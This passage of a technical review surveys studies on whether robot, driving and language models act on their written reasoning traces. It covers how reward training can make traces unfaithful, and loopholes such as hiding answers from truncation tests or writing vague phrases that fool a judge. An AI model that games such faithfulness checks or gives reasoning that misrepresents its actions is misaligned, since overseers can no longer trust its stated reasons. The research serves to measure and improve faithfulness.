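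### When success teaches a policy to read

The part of the policy that chooses actions does affect the result, so it can learn to use the reasoning trace if doing so makes success more likely.

In the braking example, the imitation data never paired an obstacle with the trace "road clear". A policy that writes its own traces will sometimes produce that pair by mistake. When it does, M2 would brake and avoid a crash, while M1 would drive on and crash, so the reward favours M2's action. Reinforcement therefore supplies some of the examples that imitation lacked, but in this case they train the policy to ignore its text.

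Rewarding task success favours following the trace when the trace is the better guide. Suppose a robot must open the right one of two drawers, and working out which takes several steps of arithmetic. The policy names the right drawer 90% of the time when it writes out the steps, but the part that acts can't do the arithmetic in a single pass. At first, that part follows the trace in 20% of attempts and picks a drawer at random in the rest.

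| Drawer opened | Share of attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The one the trace named | 60% | 90% |
| The other one | 40% | 10% |

Average success is 58%, so opening the named drawer has a positive advantage on average, and opening the other drawer has a negative one. Training therefore pushes the policy to follow its trace more often.

This also provides a useful signal for training the trace. The attempt succeeds 60% of the time when the trace names the right drawer and 40% when it names the wrong one. The difference of 20 percentage points equals the share of attempts in which the action follows the trace. A policy whose actions already follow its trace some of the time can therefore learn to follow it more often and to write better traces. If the actions never followed the trace, the difference would be zero and the policy would get no signal to improve what it writes.

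If the arithmetic is easy, the part that acts can find the right drawer, say, 95% of the time without the trace. Assuming its errors are independent of the trace's, only the direct choice is right in 9.5% of attempts, and only the trace is right in 4.5%. When the two disagree, the direct choice is right about twice as often, so training on success will teach the policy to ignore the trace.

### What reinforcement changed in DeepThinkVLA

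Yin and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA before and after reinforcement learning, both under normal conditions and after altering how the simulated robot's movements played out. They also ran each version with its reasoning masked (placeholders replaced the words of the trace).

| Model | Normal | Altered movements | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 points |
| Imitation only | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 points |
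| Imitation only, trace masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 points |
| After reinforcement | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 points |
| After reinforcement, trace masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 points |

They call the text learned by imitation "fake reasoning". They conclude that reinforcement learning turned it into a working plan, because the fall shrank after that training and grew again when they masked the trace.

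The table only weakly supports this. Reinforcement reduced the fall by 7.6 points, and masking reversed 3.3 points of that reduction, less than half. Masking hurt the imitation-only model slightly more, by 3.9 points. By this measure, the trace mattered at least as much before reinforcement as after it.

The success rates under altered movements are more direct evidence of this. Reinforcement raised success by 7.8 points with the trace and 8.3 points with it masked, so the improvement was about as large without the reasoning. The simplest explanation is that practice made the robot better at moving, although writing traces while practicing might have helped it learn. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that wrote no traces at either stage, but they report its results only for normal movements. Testing it under altered movements would show whether it gained as much.

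The average obscures a large change on LIBERO's long tasks, where masking the trace under altered movements lowered the imitation-only model's score by 8.2 points but the reinforced model's by only 2.8. On the other three suites, the drop was 0.6 to 1.6 points larger for the reinforced model. Each suite has ten tasks, normally with 50 episodes each, so these smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

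On familiar movements, the version that never wrote traces shows how much the reasoning helped at each stage:

| Training | All four suites | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no traces | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| Imitation with traces | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Imitation and reinforcement, no traces | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Imitation and reinforcement, with traces | 97.0% | 96.2% |

Traces raised scores on the long tasks by 6.4 points after imitation and 6.0 after reinforcement, so their benefit did not depend on reinforcement. But masking them lowered the imitation-only model's score by just 0.4 points on average. Most of the benefit must have come from learning to write the traces rather than from reading them during the task. This fits the earlier result that driving and robot models gained from explanations they wrote after acting.

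Masking may understate how much the policy uses the trace. When Yin and colleagues replaced the trace with random content instead of placeholders, average success fell to 85.1%, and success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 60.2%. They suggest that the policy uses a trace when it has one and otherwise relies on the image. This is plausible, but it isn't clear which training stage the result describes, because in the same comparison the figures for the model's own traces match the imitation-only version, while those for masked traces match the reinforced one.

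Reinforcement learning could help little on LIBERO because most groups of attempts would have been all successes. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots, it raised the success rate from 52.5% to 59.3%. Yin and colleagues did not train a version without traces on that benchmark, so the gain could again have come from better movement alone. They describe their evidence as functional, not mechanistic. They trained their physical robot only by imitation because trial and error would have been unsafe.

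### Two scores for a reasoning trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) followed language models through reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, ciphers, sudoku and matrix manipulation. They scored the models' reasoning traces in two ways.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when the trace stops early. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of the trace's T tokens. Then

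CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are equal and at most ln 2, or 0.69, with natural logarithms. For a trace with four tokens, the score works like this:

| Probability of the final answer after tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
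| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the answer was fixed before the model wrote more than one token. In the third, it depended on the whole trace. In the second, it depended on the second token, but the score is low because the rest of the trace changed nothing. A weakness of CIR is therefore that a low score can mean either that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning or that it depended only on the beginning.

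*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone could work out the answer from the trace without the question. After deleting the answer from the trace, the researchers gave the trace to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the question is "What is the area of a rectangle 6 metres by 7 metres?" The trace "multiply 6 by 7" scores 1 because the verifier gets 42 from it with or without the question. The trace "multiply the width by the height" scores 0 because the verifier gets 42 only with the question. The score therefore measures the trace's clarity, not whether the trace caused the model's answer. As written, the formula also gives a score of 1 if the verifier finds no answer either time.

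### Better answers, idler traces

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on each of 40 puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 puzzles and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 puzzles. The scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Low CIR might just mean that the traces became decisive early, as in the second row above. To check whether the model needed to reason at all, the researchers trained it again to answer immediately. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model could do without the traces, since the version that answered immediately was on average 5.3 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the reasoning version was ahead by 18 points.

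The drawer example predicts this pattern. If a direct route works, reinforcement improves that route and gives the trace no useful signal. The model has to succeed through the trace when the direct route fails. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, reinforcement raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

A reasoning trace that doesn't affect the model's answer can also get shorter during training. When the researchers trained another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its reasoning shrank to "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its instructions. The length limit may have encouraged this, since a long trace can use up the tokens the model needs for its answer.

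### A few good traces first

Yu and colleagues then picked eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero. Before reinforcement, they trained the model to imitate between 2 and 512 traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. This training covered only the reasoning text, so it taught the model how to work through a puzzle without directly teaching it the answer.

| Expert traces imitated first | CIR after reinforcement | SR after reinforcement | Accuracy |
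|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 | higher in most cases |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | 50% or more |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | 50% or more |

Both scores kept rising during reinforcement learning once the model could write out its steps in a usable form. Imitation seems to have taught the model to write useful reasoning, and training on success then strengthened its use of that reasoning. Part of the rise in CIR may reflect longer traces, though, because CIR and trace length were strongly correlated (0.7 in a smaller model), and a longer trace can delay the point at which the answer becomes likely.

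The researchers also raised the scores without any expert traces, by adding one of them to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + α × SR, or correctness of the answer + β × CIR

With α or β set to 1, the chosen score rose, the other score generally rose too, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR improved even under a stricter version that first removed any restatement of the question, to keep the model from earning a high SR by copying the question into its trace.

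CIR has a similar loophole, which the experiments do not rule out. A model could compute its answer early and learn not to output it when someone cuts the trace short. That would raise CIR without making the answer depend more on the content of the reasoning. A good test of whether the reward had worked as intended would be to change a number halfway through the trace and check whether the answer changes to match.

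### Strong chess, weak explanations

Chess is unusually well suited to studying skill and explanation separately, because a network can learn to play without words and a chess engine can check every claim. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on two main kinds of example before reinforcement learning. The first gave a position and the best move. The second gave a position, the best line of play for the next four to six moves (counting each side's moves separately), and the expected change in the engine's evaluation. Neither kind contained explanations, though the larger training runs mixed in some data that did.

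Reinforcement learning produced strong play from both starting points. But the reasoning of the model first trained on single best moves became unfaithful, and often had little to do with the good move that followed it. The model first trained on lines of play mostly chose moves that agreed with its reasoning, and its training was more stable.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first model had strong hidden ability but was poor at reasoning in words, so it might have been justifying moves it had already chosen. In the drawer example's terms, its direct route was better than its written one. Practice with lines of play may have improved the written route, because the model had to write out what would follow each move and how good the result would be.

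Their measure of faithfulness actually measures consistency, since another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each move agreed with the trace. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, because a move that contradicts the analysis can't have followed from it in the way the text suggests.

However, reinforcement reduced false statements about the board in all of the training runs, even though the reward did not depend on whether the text was true. If success had been entirely independent of the traces, the reward would not have directly encouraged true ones. Either the traces had some influence on the moves, or a better understanding of the board improved both.

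### When reinforcement undoes good supervision

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained two language models on 10,000 written analyses of chess positions. Each analysis compared three candidate moves, estimated the chance of winning after each, and chose the move with the highest estimate. After this training, the models' moves agreed with their reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the quality of the move.

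| Model and training | Found the best move | Chose the move it had rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then rewarded for moves | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, supervised | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then rewarded for moves | 54.1% | 31.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the second model played much better but contradicted its own estimates more than two thirds of the time. The average error of those estimates also rose by 112%. Qwen3-8B's error rose by 46%, and the number of distinct moves it compared per position fell from 2.20 to 1.65, often because it listed the same move again.

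The supervised models show why this could happen. They nearly always chose the move they had rated highest, but that was the best move only about a fifth of the time. A policy that followed these ratings could improve only by learning to judge positions accurately in writing, which is hard. Choosing the move some other way was evidently easier, and the reward did not penalise moves that contradicted the written ratings. The move might still have depended on another part of the trace, such as the order of the candidate moves.

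When Kim and colleagues also rewarded each claim that an engine could check, agreement rose to 97.8% and 98.5%, and play was slightly better than under the reward for moves alone. They found a similar decline on school-level mathematics, where reinforcement learning after supervised training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0% but lowered the share of final answers that matched the reasoning's conclusion from 82.1% to 62.1%.

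### Driving models before and after

Foutter and colleagues looked for the same separation in driving. They compared NVIDIA's Alpamayo model before and after its reinforcement stage on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to the human driver's, separately for steering and speed.

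Steering improved most reliably when the annotator judged the reinforced model's trace to be better. But it also improved in some cases where neither trace fitted the scene or where the older trace was better. When the two traces were much alike, speed improved by a similar amount whether or not they fitted the scene. So the path could improve while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which is fair because splitting 200 scenes by the type of change leaves few in some groups, and the comparison doesn't show whether the path depended on the trace in either version. NVIDIA's reinforcement stage also rewards the quality of the reasoning and its agreement with the motion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on task success.

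Their own driving model is a cleaner case, and its result conflicts with the chess studies. They rewarded the model for keeping path errors small and formatting its output correctly, but not for the content of its reasoning. They then used Gemini to judge whether the scene, explanation, decision and path were consistent with each other. The share of outputs that passed rose from 27.7% to 43.4% on German roads and from 31.8% to 47.4% on American roads.

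Most of this improvement was in how well the path fitted the words. On the German roads, agreement between the stated decision and the path rose from 60.1% to 73.6%, while the share of scene descriptions that fitted the image rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%. The average path error fell by about a third. A car that drives better will more often do what a sensible sentence recommends, even if the sentence has no effect on its driving. Driving decisions such as "slow down" are also much vaguer than a chess model's numerical estimates, so good driving is less likely to contradict them.

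The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is still the strongest sign that reinforcement can make a driving model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Substituted traces had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. The comparison can't establish that reinforcement caused the difference. Even if it did, that training rewarded agreement between words and actions, so the result is little evidence of what a reward for task success alone would do.

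### Why the studies disagree about the decisive stage

Yin and colleagues identify reinforcement as the decisive step, while Dionisopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervised data. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a few supervised traces determined whether reinforcement helped. In Kim and colleagues' work, reinforcement undid what supervision had taught. Differences in the policies' starting points explain much of this conflict.

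The chess model trained on single moves could already play well without words, so its written analysis could add little to its reward. Kim and colleagues' models wrote orderly analyses, but the estimates in them were poor guides to the best move. On the puzzles Yu and colleagues singled out, however, expert traces gave the model a method that worked better than its direct guesses. In each case, reinforcement strengthened whichever approach succeeded more often, and the supervised stage had largely determined which one that was.

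This explanation fits the results, but no study has tested it directly. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different measures. Yin and colleagues hid the trace, Yu and colleagues cut it short, and the chess and driving studies mostly compared the trace with the actions. These measures can move in opposite directions in a single model. If M2 becomes a better driver, its trace and actions will agree more often, but hiding the trace will still have no effect.

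Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can estimate whether it will strengthen or weaken the link between a policy's trace and its actions. The developer runs the supervised policy with its trace masked and records how often it succeeds, then has a separate controller or a scripted policy carry out the decisions named in the supervised policy's own traces and records how often those succeed. If the masked policy succeeds more often, a reward for success alone will probably weaken any link between trace and action. If the written decisions succeed more often, the same reward may strengthen the link. Running the same set of trace substitutions before and after reinforcement would show whether the link changed as expected.

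## Training and design choices that make actions depend on the reasoning

Rewarding success makes a policy follow its reasoning trace only where following it is the best way to succeed. A developer who wants actions to depend more on the trace can add training examples in which the two conflict, reward agreement between them, limit the inputs to the part of the network that produces actions, or choose among several sampled actions at run time. Other developers instead train with reasoning that the policy later leaves out.

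### Traces that contradict the demonstration

In the braking example, a small share of conflicting training examples was enough to separate M1, which acts on its trace, from M2, which acts on the image. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a version of this idea to train π0.5. They replace about 5% of the traces with text that contradicts the recorded movement, always opening with "Do not grasp the" and the name of the target. No recording shows what the robot should do instead, so they exclude these examples from the ordinary imitation loss. They penalise the model for staying close to the recorded movement:

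penalty = max(0, 0.3 − d)²

Here d is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded movements, in normalised units, averaged over 15 time steps and eight coordinates (seven joints and the gripper). Training adds the average penalty to the imitation loss with a weight of 1.

Suppose the recorded arm reaches for a mug and the trace reads "Do not grasp the mug". If the model predicts nearly the same reach, with d = 0.05, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.05)², or 0.0625. The penalty falls to 0.01 at d = 0.2 and is zero when d is 0.3 or more. M2 predicts the same movement whatever the trace contains, so it could avoid the penalty only by predicting the wrong movement for the matching traces too.

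π0.5 is the smaller robot policy mentioned earlier, which barely reacted to conflicting traces without such examples. The larger one, which already reacted, is NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. It gained nothing measurable from the penalty, so Puthumanaillam and colleagues left it out.

The penalty makes the action respond to the text, but it doesn't determine how. An arm that reaches for a different object, backs away or knocks the mug over avoids the penalty equally well. The penalty can also require a larger change in the action than the text does. A robot could obey "do not grasp" by moving its arm as recorded and keeping the gripper open, but then only one of the eight coordinates would change, and it would have to differ by 2.4 on average to bring d up to 0.3.

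Because every contradicting trace begins with the same four words, the model could also satisfy the penalty by learning to move differently after those words and ignoring everything else in the traces. To rule this out, a tester could insert an ordinary trace that names a different object and check whether the arm goes to that object.

The full recipe, with the new reasoning labels, raised success rates considerably. RoboLab-120 and MolmoSpaces are simulated benchmarks on which neither model had trained.

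| Benchmark | π0.5, before and after | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2% → 45.1% | 20.6% → 44.9% |
| RoboLab-120, default instructions | 28.0% → 45.3% | 36.8% → 48.8% |
| RoboLab-120, specific instructions | 28.1% → 45.0% | 39.7% → 51.2% |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8% → 45.0% | 39.0% → 57.6% |

On 50 tasks that Puthumanaillam and colleagues designed to require reasoning, π0.5 gained 46.8 points and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy gained 50.0. On a physical arm, π0.5 gained 82.2 points. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy improved without the penalty, so large gains don't require it. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the penalty contributed to π0.5's gains.

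A separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote the traces in these tests. That is probably why π0.5 became equally successful with vague and specific instructions, since the larger model could infer what a vague instruction meant and write it into the trace. If so, π0.5 was acting on the text, although fine-tuning may also have improved its own ability to interpret vague instructions.

A trace from another model is more like a running instruction than the policy's own reasoning. It may well cause the movement. But whether "the marker must be in the pot" was the reason for "move towards the marker" depends on how Qwen produced the text, and we can't find that out by training π0.5 to obey it.

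### The same method in language models

Language-model researchers had earlier used a different form of counterfactual training. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a 20-billion-parameter teacher model to write explanations for training a 3-billion-parameter student. For some questions, they gave the teacher a wrong answer as if it were right. For example, if the question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher would have to write an explanation supporting "yes". The student was then trained to output "yes" when given the question and this explanation.

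The student therefore learned which answer to give, while π0.5 learned only to avoid a particular movement. Wrong answers are easy to supply for a multiple-choice question, but to train a robot the same way, a developer would need a recording or a reliable simulation of the arm doing what the altered trace describes.

The method made the students' explanations better predictors of their answers and left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues also randomly replaced half of the words in each student's explanations and measured how far accuracy fell. For a student trained on explanations written by people, accuracy fell by as little as 1.1 points on a commonsense test, so its answers depended little on its explanations. Counterfactual training made the students' accuracy fall more with damaged explanations and rise more with better ones. The gain from better explanations matters for correcting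 a policy through its trace.

Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, the reverse of the pattern in the two robot models. Both results are plausible, because a larger language model can answer more questions without working through them, while a robot model with a larger language component may distinguish better between instructions. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy needs counterfactual examples.

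*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the original model's reasoning so that a reader could predict from it how that model would answer a related question. The original answer stays the same. For a driving model, "slow down for the junction" might become "slow down because the light is red" if the car would have kept its speed on green. The new text describes the behaviour better, but M2 could learn to write it too, since a by-product trace can describe behaviour very accurately.

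### Rewarding consistency with a critic

Foutter and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make a driving model's words and path fit together. Their critic, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model called Pinocchio, checks five pairs:

- the scene and the description of it
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

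For each pair, the critic estimates the probability c that the second element is consistent with the first. The reward combines these estimates with the path error and a term for correct formatting:

reward = − path error + Σ log c + format term

The logarithm heavily penalizes a single mismatched pair. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If it gives one of them 0.1 instead, the sum falls to −2.72. The separate scores can also be used in training to identify which kind of mismatch occurred, unlike a single score for success.

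The proof that faithful reasoning must pass the checks examines the links between stages one at a time. Under the strict definition, each stage of a faithful policy depends only on the stage before it, so a perfect critic would find every neighbouring pair consistent. The justification affects the path only through the decision, so the justification and the path would be consistent as well. A policy that sometimes fails a check therefore can't be faithful in this sense.

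This argument holds only if the words keep their ordinary meaning. The policy described earlier writes "road clear" when it sees an obstacle and brakes when it reads "road clear". Its action depends entirely on its text, and overwriting the text changes the action, so it meets the causal part of the definition. A perfect critic would still reject it, because braking doesn't fit a clear road. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithful reasoning in plain language, the only kind an operator can use. As noted earlier, it isn't sufficient, since M2 also passes every check.

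Foutter and colleagues compared several rewards by training the same supervised model with each. The models trained on American roads, and the table gives their results on about 20,000 scenes from German roads.

| Reward | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Scene and description | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error alone | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
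| Path error, plus traces that predict the path | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Path error, plus a test with swapped traces | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Judge that compares the trace with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path error, plus the critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The critic produced the highest consistency, with a path error 3.7% higher than the model trained on path error alone. It also scored highest on American roads, at 64.8% compared with 62.4% for the judge. The judge did better at making descriptions fit the scene. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy is also relatively low for scene and description, at 81%, compared with 78% for description and justification and 94% for justification and decision.

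The critic-trained policy's lead over the judge is hard to interpret because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the labels that trained Pinocchio and the scores in the table. The policy was therefore trained on a signal very close to the one used to score it. If Gemini tends to accept a certain vague phrase as consistent with almost any path, the policy could learn to write that phrase and score well. Four human annotators checked 100 traces, and their majority agreed with Gemini on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the pair. This agreement is better evidence for the 18-point gain over path error alone than for the 4-point gain over the judge.

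Training can also raise consistency by changing the text to match the action. If a policy plans to keep its speed but writes "slow down", it can get the same reward by changing either the text or the plan. Changing the text is often easier, and it leaves the path as independent of the text as before.

The reward with swapped traces is the only one in the table that intervenes on the reasoning. It produced almost the same consistency as path error alone, but it doesn't aim to improve consistency, and the path might have come to depend more on the text without agreeing with it more often. Substituting traces in all of these finished models would show whether any reward had changed that dependence. The scenes with painted-in hazards can't settle this, because the critic-trained policy's advantage there came from only two scenes.

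Yu and colleagues trained on their score for causal importance. Training on a measure of dependence like this comes closer to making actions depend on the reasoning, but it also has loopholes. A developer should therefore train on one measure and use another, preferably an intervention, for the final test.

### Limiting what the acting part can see

A more direct approach is to remove the route that M2 uses by giving the part of the network that computes the action only the reasoning as input. The scene can then affect the action only through the reasoning. This builds the strict chain in Foutter and colleagues' definition into the network instead of encouraging it through training.

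A model whose actions must depend on its written reasoning is easy to build incorrectly. In π0.5 or Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, image information can still reach the action part through the vectors at the trace positions, even if its direct access to the image is blocked. To prevent this, the developer has to convert the trace into plain text and process it again in a network that never received the image. A tester would still have to check that the words keep their ordinary meaning.

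The larger problem is that a sentence contains too little information to specify a movement. Choosing one of the 729 stock phrases that Zawalski and colleagues use for robot movements conveys at most log₂ 729, or 9.5 bits. If a movement consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, specifying it takes 56 bits. For example, "move left" doesn't specify how far or how fast to move, or whether there is an obstacle in the way.

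Hierarchical robot policies make actions depend on the reasoning by withholding the original instruction from the controller. A planner turns the instruction into subtasks, and the controller receives only the current subtask and the camera images. The controller can locate a mug in the images, for example, but it needs the subtask to identify the mug as the relevant object.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues built a system of this kind to compare with their own method. GPT-5.5 receives the first image and writes a plan of up to 12 subtasks, each usually a complete pick-and-place movement. An unmodified π0.5 receives the current subtask in place of the original instruction. GPT-5.5 checks every 30 simulation steps whether the subtask is complete, and the system moves to the next subtask after two positive checks in a row.

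Several details of this design show what a subtask can fail to pass on:

- "Move the carton, then put whatever was hidden behind it into the bowl" can't become a list of named objects, because the first image doesn't show what is behind the carton. The planner passes such instructions through unchanged, which restores the controller's access to the full instruction.
- GPT-5.5 writes the plan only once. If an object rolls away or someone moves the bowl, the controller can see the change but the subtask stays the same.
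- A subtask also ends when its time runs out. If the robot has failed to pick up the apple, the next subtask begins anyway.

Withholding the instruction also doesn't guarantee that the controller will depend on the subtask. In the three LIBERO suites where the scene reveals most of the task, a controller could ignore the subtask and still succeed. Withholding the instruction works only when the scene permits several tasks and the subtask alone identifies the right one. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) follow this principle when collecting data for their method, ICLR (in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning). They arrange the objects so that several tasks are possible from the same starting position.

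A developer can also replace the sentence with a line of five points on the camera image, marking where the gripper should go between now and the end of the task. The points are more precise than a sentence like "move left" because they can specify a route around a glass. They still don't give depth or the moment to close the gripper, so the policy also receives the images, and M2's route is still possible.

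A designer could also crop the image to the objects that the trace mentions. The controller would keep the exact position of the mug but lose the rest of the scene. This would be dangerous in a car, because the crop would remove any pedestrian whom the trace left out. A design that removes more of the direct route from image to action relies more on the reasoning to mention everything that matters.

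### Choosing an action that fits the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) select among a policy's actions as the robot works, without changing the policy itself. The policy is a version of π0 that they first fine-tuned to write a plan, note what it had done and name the next step. On familiar tasks, their smallest model's plans were always correct. Most failures came from movements that did not follow the plan, such as picking up cream cheese when the plan named soup.

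After each new plan, their system does three things:

1. The policy samples ten possible sequences of movements, each lasting until the policy would write its next plan.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the plan, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

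On LIBERO's ten long tasks, this method raised success to between 94% and 97%, depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, taking ten samples instead of one raised success by 15%. The method's largest advantage over others came when the camera angle and background changed. It succeeded 45% of the time under those conditions, over 17% better than the next best method.

Selection works only on what the policy already offers. If each sample has a probability p of fitting the plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K samples fits is

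1 − (1 − p)^K

In the braking example, suppose the road is clear and the trace reads "brake". M3, which responds to both trace and image, brakes in 30% of samples, so the chance that at least one of ten samples brakes is 97%. M2 brakes in only 1% of samples, so the same chance is 10%. Selection can therefore make a policy that sometimes follows the text follow it almost always, but it does little for a policy that rarely follows it.

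The judge's mistakes also matter more when good samples are rare. For example, a judge might accept 90% of sequences that fulfil the plan and 10% of those that don't. If 20% of the samples are good, 69% of the accepted sequences will be good, but this falls to 8% if only 1% of the samples are good. Wu, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o is least reliable when objects block the view or when the outcome depends on fine contact between gripper and object.

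When GPT-4o selects among the policy's sampled action sequences, the plan causally affects what the robot does, because a different plan would lead GPT-4o to accept a different sequence. This is true of the whole system even if the policy ignores the text when generating its samples. But GPT-4o checks only whether the final image matches the plan, so it could accept a sequence that knocks over a bottle before putting the soup in the basket if the damage seemed irrelevant to the plan. The stated reason for moving the soup does not affect the selection.

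The method also needs good predictions. In these experiments, copies of the simulator predicted the outcome, so the predictions were about as accurate as they could be. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The system took 347 milliseconds with ten samples, and waiting for GPT-4o was the main source of delay. That may be acceptable for a robot packing groceries, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost five metres in that time.

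### Training with reasoning and leaving it out in use

Writing a trace before every action is slow, and an action model doesn't always need one. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, asked why reasoning helps robots and whether they could keep the benefit without the delay. They compared several ways of training on the same demonstrations and embodied chain-of-thought labels:

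- *Reasoning dropout* removes the trace from some of the training examples, so the policy learns to act with or without it.
- *Reasoning pre-training* teaches the network to write traces first and to act afterwards.
- *Co-training* teaches both at once, in separate examples.
- *Scaffolding* supplies traces as input during training but doesn't teach the policy to write them.
- *Thinking tokens* are meaningless filler of about the same length as a trace.

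On the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, the policy trained with dropout succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for a policy that wrote a full trace each time. Relative to a policy that had no reasoning data, pre-training raised the success rate by 5.4 points, scaffolding by 2.9 and co-training by 1.9, while thinking tokens lowered it by 3.8. This suggests that the content of the labels helped the network learn, and that extra computation did not. The thinking-token result comes from a model with only about a billion parameters, so it may not hold for larger ones.

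The policies without traces ran about three times faster. On a physical robot with more varied tasks, they still beat the policy trained without reasoning data, but full reasoning worked best. When the dropout policy skipped its trace on the robot, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues found a similar split between simulation and reality. Their robot attempts a new task after a few demonstrations, without further training. During training, they hid a random share of the drawn lines, from none to all, so that the robot's actions would not depend too heavily on lines that might be wrong.

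| Test | No reasoning data | Trained with lines, skips them in use | Trained with lines, draws them in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, success | 16.3% | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| Physical robot, poking objects, success | 48.3% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Physical robot, pick and place, score | 22.5% | 46.7% | 60.0% |

In simulation, drawing the lines made the robot perform much worse. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the simulated data had too little variety to teach the model to draw them reliably, and that wrong lines led to wrong movements. The physical training data were more varied, so the lines were better, and they were also needed more. The evidence from the physical robot is weaker, though, because the difference in poking is four more successes in 60 attempts.

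The simulation result is also indirect evidence that the policy's actions depend on its reasoning. Drawing bad lines lowered its success by 21 points, which would be unlikely if the lines did not affect its actions. Random hiding had reduced the policy's reliance on its reasoning but had not eliminated it.

Two newer robot models use similar training. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) blanks each part of the reasoning in 10% of examples and keeps the markers around it, so that an empty trace resembles the model's training data. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) labels each training example as one with or without reasoning, with the stated aim of reducing reliance on the visible text.

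Dropout makes the trace less likely to explain the action. When the trace is missing, the policy has to learn to go directly from image to action, as in M2. Once it can act equally well without the trace, training gives it little incentive to use the trace when one is present. If the policy also skips the trace in use, there is no explanation to check. A developer could have it write one after acting, but that text could not have caused the action.

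Dropout makes the results of removing the trace easier to interpret. A policy trained with dropout has seen many empty traces, so if it succeeds less often when the trace is missing, unfamiliar input can't explain the decline. The decline is therefore better evidence that the policy was using the trace's content.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues had their physical robot draw a new line only every eighth step. It did about as well as when it drew one at every step and ran roughly eight times faster, although they tested this on one task with ten attempts per setting. The policy could then keep both a readable intention and most of its speed, provided the intention doesn't go out of date between updates.

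### The cost of obeying the trace

A policy that acts on its reasoning will also act on mistakes in that reasoning. Counterfactual training directly teaches it to do so. In the braking example, the training would show the car an obstacle with the trace "road clear" and penalise it for braking. Run-time selection has a similar effect. When M3 has an obstacle in view but its trace reads "road clear", ten samples would again almost always include one that follows the trace and drives on.

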